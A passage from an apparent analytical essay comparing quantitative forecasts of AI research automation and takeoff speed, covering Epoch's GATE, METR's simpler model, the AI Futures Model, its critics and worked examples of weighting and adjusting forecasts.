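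Kwa's model takes the growth of chips as an input. In GATE, that growth depends on how much the economy invests, which depends on what investors expect AI to produce. Epoch AI models this with a single planner for the world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. The planner tries to maximize the benefit people get from consumption over time. Because spending in one year affects automation and output for decades, a computer has to search for the best choices for all years at once.

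More training compute lets AI do more kinds of task, and more compute for running AI adds "digital workers" on tasks it can already do. Both raise output, part of which pays for more chips and research. With the default settings, AI can do every task once effective training compute reaches about 10^36.5 operations, roughly 10^11 times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Automation begins to spread at about a millionth of that level, and each tenfold increase from there automates another 15% of tasks. Running AI for longer can replace some of the training.

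In GATE, AI improves AI only indirectly. GATE measures research input in money, so AI researchers speed up software progress only by making the world richer. With the default exponents, doubling the software research budget raises the growth rate of software efficiency by 10%, while doubling efficiency lowers it by 20%. The budget must therefore grow almost fivefold for every doubling of efficiency to keep the growth rate constant. Software efficiency also has a ceiling, which the paper puts at 10,000 times the 2025 level in one place and 100,000 times in another. Some of Kwa's runs go far beyond both figures.

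These models still project fast growth. When Epoch AI announced *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. The economic gains came over roughly a decade, with growth at two to 20 times its historical rate of about 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year once AI can do about 50–70% of them.

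These growth rates depend on how easily output from automated tasks can make up for a shortage in other tasks. If AI labour were unlimited in 60% of tasks and people moved to the other 40%, GATE's default setting would make the economy's effective labour force ten times as large. Kwa's stricter rule for research gives a factor of only 2.5.

These runs are not a reliable source of dates. In the default run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They reran the model with investors who doubt that full automation is possible, developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who can't change tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and explosive around full automation. The first two changes cut initial investment only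 to about 15% of output, still far above what companies were spending, and Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the difference. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

The compute gap is again the main parameter that can make GATE predict a fast takeoff. If AI can do few additional tasks until shortly before it can do them all, automation arrives abruptly. But no plausible setting produces a takeoff driven by software alone. Potlogea and Ho calculate that software could improve by several factors of ten within a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year.

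### The case for slower progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that new technology changes the economy only as fast as people and institutions can reorganise their work around it, which usually takes decades. Davidson accepted much of this. He expected AI to be able to do almost all cognitive tasks within a few years, but guessed that companies would need about ten years to go from using it for 20% of those tasks to more than 95%. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate Potlogea and Ho cite, expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years.

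Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest economic growth, but a much weaker reason to expect slow AI research. A laboratory can give a new model to its own engineers as soon as it works, without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator. Slow adoption elsewhere holds back the laboratory mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. Acemoglu could therefore be right about output even if a fast-takeoff model is right about research.

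The claim that some tasks will resist automation applies to research too. Davidson suggested that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that were far from able to automate the rest. AI could likewise master work that has plentiful examples and is easy to check, while struggling where training data are scarce or failures have serious consequences. Davidson answered that 90% automation would speed up research and attract so much investment that the remaining 10% would not take long to automate.

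The strength of that answer depends on labour's weight in research. The tenfold gain in labour at 90% automation raises research output 3.5-fold with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, but only 1.6-fold with the middle of Kwa's range. Recent evidence favours faster automation of some of the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author almost doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. However, the progress he describes is strongest in software engineering that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. Choosing research directions is hard to check and needs more new ideas, so his evidence is least informative about the tasks that matter most to the slower case.

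Arguments about the limits on scaling are harder to answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was cheap only while it was a small part of training. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the training budget, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total cost. If it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as high. On hardware, *GATE* cites estimates that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations, and that a new chip factory takes about two years to build.

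Kwa replies that developers have repeatedly found new things to scale, from the first stage of training to the time a model spends on each answer, and that one or two more could keep progress going. But in his own model, progress depends heavily on growth in compute and staff. If both stopped growing in 2029, with every other input in the middle of its range, AI would still automate 95% of research tasks by about 2033 but would not reach 99% until after 2100.

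## Models that can give a fast takeoff

Kwa's model cannot produce a fast takeoff under his settings because it omits both a capability trend that steepens by itself and research taste as a separate skill in which AI can overtake people. The AI Futures Project's models include these features, so their results depend heavily on how sharply the trend steepens and how fast AI's research taste improves.

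### The April 2025 models behind *AI 2027*

The forecasters published two models with the scenario, one to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive and one for what happens afterwards. The simpler version of the first model extended METR's time-horizon trend. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, with a median of 4.5 months for the first doubling, and ran until AI reached the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that horizon at ten years of human work, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. The model then moved the arrival date earlier to account for AI's growing help with research. The more elaborate version estimated when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, and added time for the gap between a benchmark and real work.

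The takeoff model covered the milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters guessed how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up. At a constant tenfold speed-up, a step that would take people ten years would take one, but in the model the speed-up grew during each step. With median settings, each doubling of the speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before.

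The timelines model also depended on the shape of the horizon trend. Lifland told AXRP that he had assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to faster-than-exponential ("superexponential") growth and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth. He thought the trend should be superexponential, but he gave the two main options equal weight because he knew of little empirical support for his view and many people disagreed with it.

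### titotal's criticism of the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the timelines model. In the model's superexponential version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so if the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026.

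The modellers had also fixed the 10%, with no range of uncertainty. The table shows how much this number affects the months until AI reaches a required horizon, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. It assumes 2,000 working hours in a year and doesn't account for AI's help with research.

| Required horizon | Doubling time constant | Each doubling 1% shorter | Each doubling 8% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
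|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 | 43 | 32 | 29 |
| 10 years | 73 | 68 | 42 | 37 |
| 1,000 years | 103 | 93 | 48 | 41 |

With a constant doubling time, raising the required time horizon from 1.5 months to 1,000 years delays the superhuman coder by almost five years. On the steepest curve, it adds only one year. A forecaster who uses that curve needs only a rough estimate of the required time horizon, but an accurate estimate of the curve's steepness.

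METR's data were not enough to determine how steeply time horizons would grow. When titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the 11 available points, both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Another criticism concerned how much AI already speeds up research. When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, it implied that AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

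### What the forecasters changed and what they defended

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the forecasters traced the implausible backward run largely to a bug. In the model, AI's speed-up of research rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the superhuman coder. The code used the geometric mean of these numbers for the halfway point, which gave 3.06. Lifland had meant to average the speed-up minus one, which gives a halfway speed-up of 1.87. Fixing this made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

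Applying all the corrections from two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These are large changes for a model that had already informed a widely read scenario, although 30% is still a substantial chance.

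The forecasters kept the superexponential curve and wrote that they should have given it more than 45% probability. One of their arguments starts from the definition of the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long people take to do them. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must grow faster than exponentially at some point.

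Their other argument is that later doublings of task length should need less progress than early ones because they depend on more widely useful skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task. To go from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks, an AI mainly has to get better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which help with nearly every long task.

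Both arguments make an eventual bend likely, but they don't show when it will happen. Growth could stay close to exponential until AI is nearly superhuman, and then the bend would not make the superhuman coder arrive much sooner. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial once tasks take weeks to months, so he found the model's curve too steep at short horizons. He also told AXRP that success rates should start to fall less sharply as tasks get longer, and that this did not seem to be happening yet. At the time of the interview, frontier models were already close to the limit of what METR's task suite could measure, so the suite may not be able to show the bend when it comes.

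The reply was more successful on the 15-nanosecond test, which shortened the starting horizon without lengthening the first doubling time. If the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, a much shorter starting horizon should come with a much longer first doubling. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years if the original curve were extended backwards this way. This doesn't show that 10% was the right steepness. The forecasters chose a median of 8% for their next model, partly because much steeper curves fitted past data badly.

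By August 2026 Lifland had raised the weight on superexponential growth to about 90%. The shift is smaller than it appears, because he spread that weight over many degrees of steepness, including one where each doubling is only 1% easier than the last. In the table, a 1% reduction gives almost the same dates as a constant doubling time.

### Automating coding

The AI Futures Model replaced the earlier pair of models in December 2025. With median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. About two years of the difference came from the new model's smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation, partly because the old model had left out that ideas get harder to find. Slower growth in compute and staff, a separate limit on compute for experiments, and revised parameters each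 added about a year.

The model has three stages that share the same equations. The first runs until AI can do all the coding. Its inputs are a company's future compute and staff, how useful AI is for coding now, and the effective compute at which the AC arrives. Lifland told AXRP that the modellers tie capability to effective compute instead of the calendar because companies cannot keep expanding spending and research staff at current rates into the 2030s. A trend based on dates would miss that slowdown and any acceleration from automated research.

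As in Kwa's model, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, but this curve levels off at 105%, so AI can take over the last coding task at a finite level of effective compute. The model also lets work on automated tasks make up slightly for a shortage of work on other tasks. If AI does 80% of coding tasks at almost no cost, coding labour rises about elevenfold, compared with fivefold under Amdahl's law. The model then takes roughly the square root of that, about 3.3, because many coders working in parallel are less useful than a few very fast ones.

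Research needs compute for experiments as well as coding labour, and the model treats the two as slightly poor substitutes. Even unlimited coding labour would therefore speed up research only by a finite factor, for which the modellers' 90% interval is 2 to 201. At the low end, automating all coding would only double the speed of research.

The first stage gives a date for the AC and the pace of research at that point. The date depends mostly on the present doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon an AC needs and the steepness of the curve. METR's note on the simpler model reports that steepness alone could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's December settings, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the date moved to 2030.

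### Automating research taste

The second stage goes from the AC to the SAR. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model multiplies taste by the rate of experiments to get total research effort, which drives software progress.

On the scale for taste, the median human researcher scores 1. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, scored 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplied the value of an experiment by about 1.5. AI's taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute. AI replaces the company's researchers once its taste is better than theirs, and the company's taste is the average of the researchers who remain and the AI systems that replaced the others. This average rises slowly while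 AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then quickly once everyone relies on AI's judgement.

The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding is already speeding up research. The stages can overlap considerably. With Kokotajlo's December settings, AI matches the median researcher's taste in May 2030, when it is making coding about ten times as fast.

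Scores beyond the human range are much less certain. Without a limit on taste, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable as the median researcher's. Kwa had no idea whether this was realistic. The modellers added limits that slow the growth of taste at high levels. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the scale within the human range, but neither the limits nor the survey measures what a superhuman researcher could do.

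### The loop after full automation

From the SAR onwards, AI improves its own taste without human researchers. Feedback from taste alone accelerates only if taste improves faster than further software gains get harder to find. The modellers call this acceleration a "taste-only singularity", and its condition corresponds to r > 1 in the general feedback loop.

In December, Lifland's median settings fell short of it. A doubling of software efficiency improved AI's taste by a factor of 2^0.248, or 1.19, but made the next gain harder by 2^0.315, or 1.24. Taste doubled after about four doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of taste took

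2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the previous one. In 38% of simulations the parameters fell on the other side of the threshold, and successive doublings got shorter.

Small changes to the parameters can cross that threshold. In August 2026, AI Futures Project reported that a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research had led Lifland to raise his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how far top researchers exceed the median. The next table applies the formula to each forecaster's values for those two parameters. It keeps the difficulty of software progress at Lifland's December median and assumes that his December figures used his older values, so it shows the formula's sensitivity, not each person's full forecast.

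| Forecaster's values | Rate at which AI's taste improves | Top researcher compared with median | Time for each doubling of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 11% shorter |

The three forecasters' August values are fairly close together, yet some give a fast takeoff and others do not. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, noted preliminary P-Zero results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. However, the tasks had checkable answers, whereas much of a research leader's work is choosing directions whose value nobody can check for months.

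Takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps adding compute. With Lifland's December settings, 26% of simulations went from AC to superintelligence in less than a year and 43% in less than three years. The median simulation took about five years. Takeoff was fastest when AI's taste improved rapidly. Slow improvement in taste, a smaller gap between top and median researchers, heavy dependence on experiment compute, or a long distance from the SAR to TED-AI could each make takeoff last more than six and a half years.

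On AXRP, Lifland gave another reason to expect early arrival and fast takeoff to go together. If the AC arrives within a year, reaching it will have taken relatively little extra compute and algorithmic progress, so the later milestones would probably need less of both as well.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

At first, the model used only time horizons to set the effective compute that an AC requires. In August 2026, the modellers added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives. Each method produces its own AC date, and the forecasters weight and combine the dates.

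Time horizons are easier to measure than coding uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does, but it is unclear how long a horizon an AC needs. Lifland estimated around 130 years of human work. Kokotajlo thought this was far more than necessary and chose a lower figure. The old model's lowest threshold, 1.5 months, is about ten doublings below Lifland's estimate, and ten doublings would take more than three years even at four months each.

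In the second method, forecasters estimate how much AI speeds up coding now and how quickly that speed-up is growing. These two estimates determine the S-shaped automation curve, and the model then calculates the level at which a company would be better off with AI alone than with human coders alone. The modellers prefer this method because its endpoint is clearer. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 20 at the AC, while the full model's median is 32. If uplift doubles every five months, the difference moves the date by about three and a half months.

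A reader objected that even a very large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. If engineers become 20 times as productive but still have to do one essential task themselves, the company can't lay them all off. The full model addresses this by assuming that AI eventually masters every task. A forecaster who uses uplift alone needs separate evidence that AI is taking over the last human tasks.

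The revenue method assumes that the leading developer's annual revenue multiplies by the same factor for each additional ECI point. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Forecasters extend this relationship until revenue reaches the level they would expect of a company that has just achieved an AC. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, but forecasters expect growth to slow and assume 5–7-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the forecast AC date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, which the method doesn't model.

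All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the AI Futures Project and made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would provide. The methods use different evidence about what an AC requires, but they share the same projections of compute and staff, and the same forecasters chose the uncertain inputs. Lifland had also seen results from a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

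### A worked uplift forecast

The simplified model needs only three numbers and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so subtracting one leaves AI's contribution. Going from a 10% speed-up to 20% then counts as one doubling, as does going from 100% to 200%.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled the speed of coding, that its contribution doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

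log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028, close to the mid-2028 median that AI Futures Project published for Kokotajlo in April, before it adopted this method. Uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
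| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | 30 | early 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | spring 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The shortest doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about 3.6 times, or once every two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo also considered that staff may exaggerate uplift. A constant exaggeration would still leave more than three doublings in under a year, or one about every 3.6 months. He chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference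 to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift grows more slowly.

The predicted date of the AC is thus quite sensitive to self-reported data of doubtful quality. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months moves that date by more than a year. The full model adds changes in the growth of compute and staff, and its doubling time shortens as AI approaches the AC. But uplift in the full model also grows almost exponentially when AI is far from the AC, so the simple calculation is a useful check on the full model.

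### Training runs and hardware

The earlier version of the model applied software improvements to the leading AI system as soon as researchers found them. In August 2026 the modellers began to simulate the training run needed to build those improvements into a new AI system, so the gains now feed back only once that system is ready.

The delay matters most in the fastest simulations, because a three-month training run is a much larger share of a six-month takeoff than of a five-year one. The change made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower for both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's settings, mainly by reducing the chance of a very fast one. Halstead suspected that the model still omitted other steps that have to happen in sequence. He gave this a 25% chance of mattering, so he set a six-month minimum for the takeoff from AC to TED-AI in 25% of simulations.

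A second August correction, which affected the dates before takeoff, removed the model's assumption that people were producing today's progress without AI. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year with AI's help and would grow tenfold without it, while time horizons double three times a year. If the model assumes that tenfold growth produced the three doublings but then projects 13-fold growth, it forecasts about 3.3 doublings a year and puts the AC earlier than it should.

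The model leaves out hardware automation, which could make takeoff faster. AI could help design chips, build factories and run the wider economy, so that compute grows faster than the model projects. These processes take longer than software research, so they would probably do little to speed up a takeoff of a few months. They matter much more in simulations where software feedback is too weak to drive a fast takeoff and the company has to wait years for more compute.

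Halstead thinks that including them would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. To approximate the effect, he capped the takeoff length in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. An eight-year takeoff then has a 25% chance of falling to two years, a 25% chance of falling to five and a 50% chance of staying the same. In December, Lifland had made a similar adjustment by raising the probability of superintelligence within three years of the AC from 43% to 60%. He raised the probability of superintelligence within one year by less, from 26% to 30%. Accounting for training runs thus removes some of the shortest takeoffs, and accounting for hardware automation removes some of the longest, but the modellers have simulated only the effect of training runs.

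### Comparison with METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters by METR's count. The extra detail lets a forecaster explore questions that Kwa's eight-parameter model can't address, such as what happens when AI masters coding well before research taste, but it also adds more assumptions that could be wrong. Kwa criticised the model's extreme sensitivity to the shape of the horizon trend and called the 105% at which coding automation levels off somewhat arbitrary. His own model avoids both assumptions, although its limit of just under 100% is also an assumption, chosen out of caution.

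Kwa's assumption about the relationship between labour and compute is more favourable to fast progress than the AI Futures Model's. In his formula, unlimited compute with a fixed amount of labour gives unlimited progress. Lifland found that implausible, so the AI Futures Model limits progress in this case. Kwa replied that developers with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. He added that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period, so the choice of assumption makes little difference to the dates.

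Kwa's most important inputs are easier to check. Researchers can estimate the share of tasks AI automates from work transcripts, controlled trials or staff surveys, then repeat the estimate to see how fast the share rises. The lack of useful data from before 2025 affects the first stage of the AI Futures Model as much as Kwa's model, and adding parameters does not solve that problem.

The change to uplift has made the two models more similar. Kwa's starting automation of 25–50% implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2 for research as a whole, while Kokotajlo uses 2 for coding. New measurements of uplift could therefore correct both models' dates.

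The part of the model that produces a fast takeoff is much harder to check. Evaluations such as P-Zero's can track AI's taste up to the level of human experts, but cannot show how much better experiments become at several times that level, or whether gains in taste will outpace the growing difficulty of research once people no longer contribute. Kwa's model has no separate taste parameter, so its agreement with the AI Futures Model on dates in the early 2030s supports the timeline but not the takeoff speed.

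## Choosing a baseline and weighting the models

A forecaster needs a baseline before anyone settles how fast takeoff would be, so it has to cover both moderate and fast models. To build it, she lists candidate models, tests them on data not used to fit them, and gives each a weight. She then adjusts for what the models leave out and writes the result as a path, with an expected value for each indicator in each quarter.

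### Listing and testing the candidates

The candidate models should differ in how they work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so giving a third of the weight to each of these and a third to trend continuation puts two thirds on one family. A better list has a trend continuation, a model with weak feedback and a model with strong feedback, even if the last two are the same program with different settings.

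A good reason to include at least one simple model is that it is easy to see which number its date depends on. But past growth in coding ability is weak evidence about what happens after AI has taken over coding, so a forecast for TED-AI also needs a detailed model.

None of the milestones has arrived, so forecasters can only test models on intermediate measures. They fit a model to data up to some date, record its projection for the following year, and compare that with the actual results. In late 2025, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, extended METR's trend and projected a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. He later wrote there that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations. One better-than-expected generation would not have changed his view much, since some variation is normal, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded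 his expectations too.

A scenario's predictions can also be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, more data had raised this to about 75%. The result depends on how the predictions are combined. Aggregating by category gave 58–66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

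A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. The AI Futures Project also attributed part of the shortfall in uplift to having overestimated uplift at the start of the scenario. The critic's argument is stronger for choosing between moderate and fast models, because benchmark scores and data centres grow in every model, whereas uplift drives the feedback loop.

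Simple models fail such tests visibly because they have few parameters to adjust. A model with 33 parameters is much easier to refit after a miss. But a detailed model also projects several measures at once, so modellers can fit it to one and check it against the others. With this kind of check, titotal exposed the bug in the April 2025 model, which was fitted to time horizons but implied far too much speed-up of research.

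Past data are more useful for ruling out models than for ranking those that remain, so a good fit is still weak support for a particular curve. Lifland told AXRP that he was conflicted about how much the fit should count. He believes that the time-horizon trend will eventually bend upwards for reasons that hardly depend on past data, so it seemed odd to him to use those data to set the steepness of the bend. He relied mainly on his judgement of how hard it is to get from one task length to another, which he wrote down before seeing what steepness it implied, and then gave some weight to the historical fit.

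### A worked mixture

Suppose two models pass the tests. The table gives their cumulative probabilities for a milestone such as the AC, along with two ways of mixing them. All the numbers are illustrative.

| By the end of | Moderate model | Fast model | 60% moderate, 40% fast | 40% moderate, 60% fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 50% | 27% | 35% |
| 2030 | 32% | 75% | 49% | 58% |
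| 2032 | 50% | 85% | 64% | 71% |
| 2035 | 70% | 92% | 79% | 83% |

Each entry in the mixtures is a weighted average of probabilities. For the end of 2030, the first mixture gives 0.6 × 32% + 0.4 × 75% = 49.2%. If the probability within each interval is spread evenly, the first mixture passes 50% in early 2031 and the second in spring 2030.

The two models' medians are four years apart, but moving 20 percentage points of weight from one to the other changes the mixture's median by only about nine months. Forecasters who disagree about the weights may therefore have closer median forecasts than they think. The fast model contributes 12 of the mixture's 15 percentage points for the end of 2027, so its 30% estimate for that date is the most important one to check for anyone mainly concerned about 2027.

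Averaging the two median dates gives almost the same answer, spring 2031, but discards the spread. The first mixture gives a 15% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 21% chance after 2035, and a plan built around 2031 could fail in either case. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the SAR in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks the chance that it arrives in 2027 is somewhat under 50% and that plans should allow for it, but he worries that some people have started to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

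The AI Futures forecasters combine their three AC dates in the same way, and all give the most weight to coding uplift. One reason is that coding uplift's growth against effective compute looks closer to exponential than time horizon growth does, so the result depends less on the shape of the curve.

Shared data and a shared model have not given them the same forecast. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published these dates for the AC:

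| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A reader who weights the three equally would give the AC about a two-thirds chance of arriving by January 2030. In the discussion of the post by Lifland and colleagues, a commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for TED-AI had not drawn closer, even as Kokotajlo's median came within two and a half years of the present. Lifland agreed that the gap in years had stayed about the same and called this somewhat concerning. The persistent gap suggests that much of the difference comes from judgements that another quarter of data won't change.

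Changing the models' weights between milestones can produce contradictory probabilities. A forecaster might do this to favor simple models for early milestones, where they extend a trend only a short way, and detailed models for later ones. Suppose the moderate model gives TED-AI a 15% chance by the end of 2030 and the fast model gives it 74%. With 40% of the weight on the moderate model and 60% on the fast one, TED-AI gets 50.4%. With those weights reversed for the AC, the AC gets 49.2%. But any company with a TED-AI also has an AC, so the AC must be at least as likely as TED-AI.

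Halstead avoided this problem by first choosing his distribution for the AC date, then reweighting the detailed model's simulations to match it. This kept each simulation's interval between AC and TED-AI. A forecaster can likewise take AC dates from a simple model and use a detailed model for takeoff, because each simulated TED-AI date comes after the AC date in the same simulation.

### Adjusting for omissions

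A forecast based on a model should also allow for errors and missing factors. In August 2026, Halstead's settings gave the AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

His cut amounts to adding another model to the mixture. Suppose he gives a weight of six sevenths to the model and one seventh to a slow alternative with no chance of an AC before 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035. His probability of an AC before 2030 falls from 70% to 6/7 × 70%, or 60%. His probability by 2035 falls from 90% to 6/7 × 90% + 1/7 × 20%, or 80%. Stating an adjustment as a weighted mixture shows how much doubt it expresses and makes it easier to dispute.

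Halstead had reasons to move his dates both earlier and later. He expected data-centre spending to be higher than in the model, because nobody had updated the model's inputs since December. Evidence that AI already had good research taste also pointed to an earlier AC. A reason for later dates was that poor judgement or misaligned goals might limit AI's usefulness for coding and might improve more slowly than its technical skill. He noted that these problems already reduce uplift today, so the trend should partly account for them, and subtracting their full effect from the forecast would count them twice. An advantage of simple trends is that they include the past effects of obstacles nobody has listed.

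Lifland again moved his AC dates later than the model's output, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and partly because data could become a tighter limit than it is in the model. He adjusted less for errors than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He defended the practice by citing the *AI 2027* timelines model, which had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He had chosen 2030 instead, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

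In November, however, Lifland and colleagues forecast that even the SAR, which comes after the superhuman coder, would probably arrive in 2027. On that view, the example's date of December 2028 had been too late, and his adjustment had made the error worse. The group's two 2025 models also differ by several years, which shows that modelling errors can be large too.

Errors in both directions are a reason to widen a distribution more than to shift it. But when the median is only two or three years away, widening usually makes it later, because a milestone can arrive decades after the median but only a few years before it. In the worked mixture with 60/40 weights, if the forecaster moves 10% of the total weight to a slow alternative that gives 0% by the end of 2028, 5% by 2030, 10% by 2032 and 20% by 2035, the median moves from early 2031 to autumn 2031. The probability of reaching the milestone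 by the end of 2027 falls only from 15% to 13.5%.

### Agreement among methods

Kokotajlo made the opposite adjustment in August, becoming slightly more confident than the model because the three methods of dating the AC agreed. He described their answers as independent because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head.

How much confidence this agreement should add depends on whether the methods can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each method's date has a standard error of 24 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a standard error of about 14 months. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 20 months, and with a correlation of 0.8 it is about 22, hardly better than one method alone. We can't tell from close agreement which case applies, because strongly correlated methods would agree even if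 all of them were years off.

The three dates are certainly correlated to some degree, because the methods share their projections of compute and staff. If companies buy fewer chips than the forecasters expect, all three dates move later. The same people's judgement about the pace of progress also affects both the uplift and the revenue settings. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

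Real-world data could reveal a shared error. Naam argues that task lengths measured inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's time horizons or the ECI implied. If benchmarks overstate progress on real work, the time-horizon method is affected most. Revenue and uplift reflect actual use, although the uplift data come largely from staff estimates. Agreement between revenue and time horizons is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two benchmarks.

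Kokotajlo also saw the scenario comparison as a fourth method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. But the comparison includes uplift and revenue, which two of the other methods already use. He moved his date forward by only one month because of it, which seems about right for overlapping evidence. To make the methods more independent, the group could have different people set the parameters for each one and publish them before anyone calculates a date.

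### Panels, surveys and prediction platforms

Panels of forecasters offer a view from outside the small group of modellers, although their questions rarely match the models' milestones.

| Source | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
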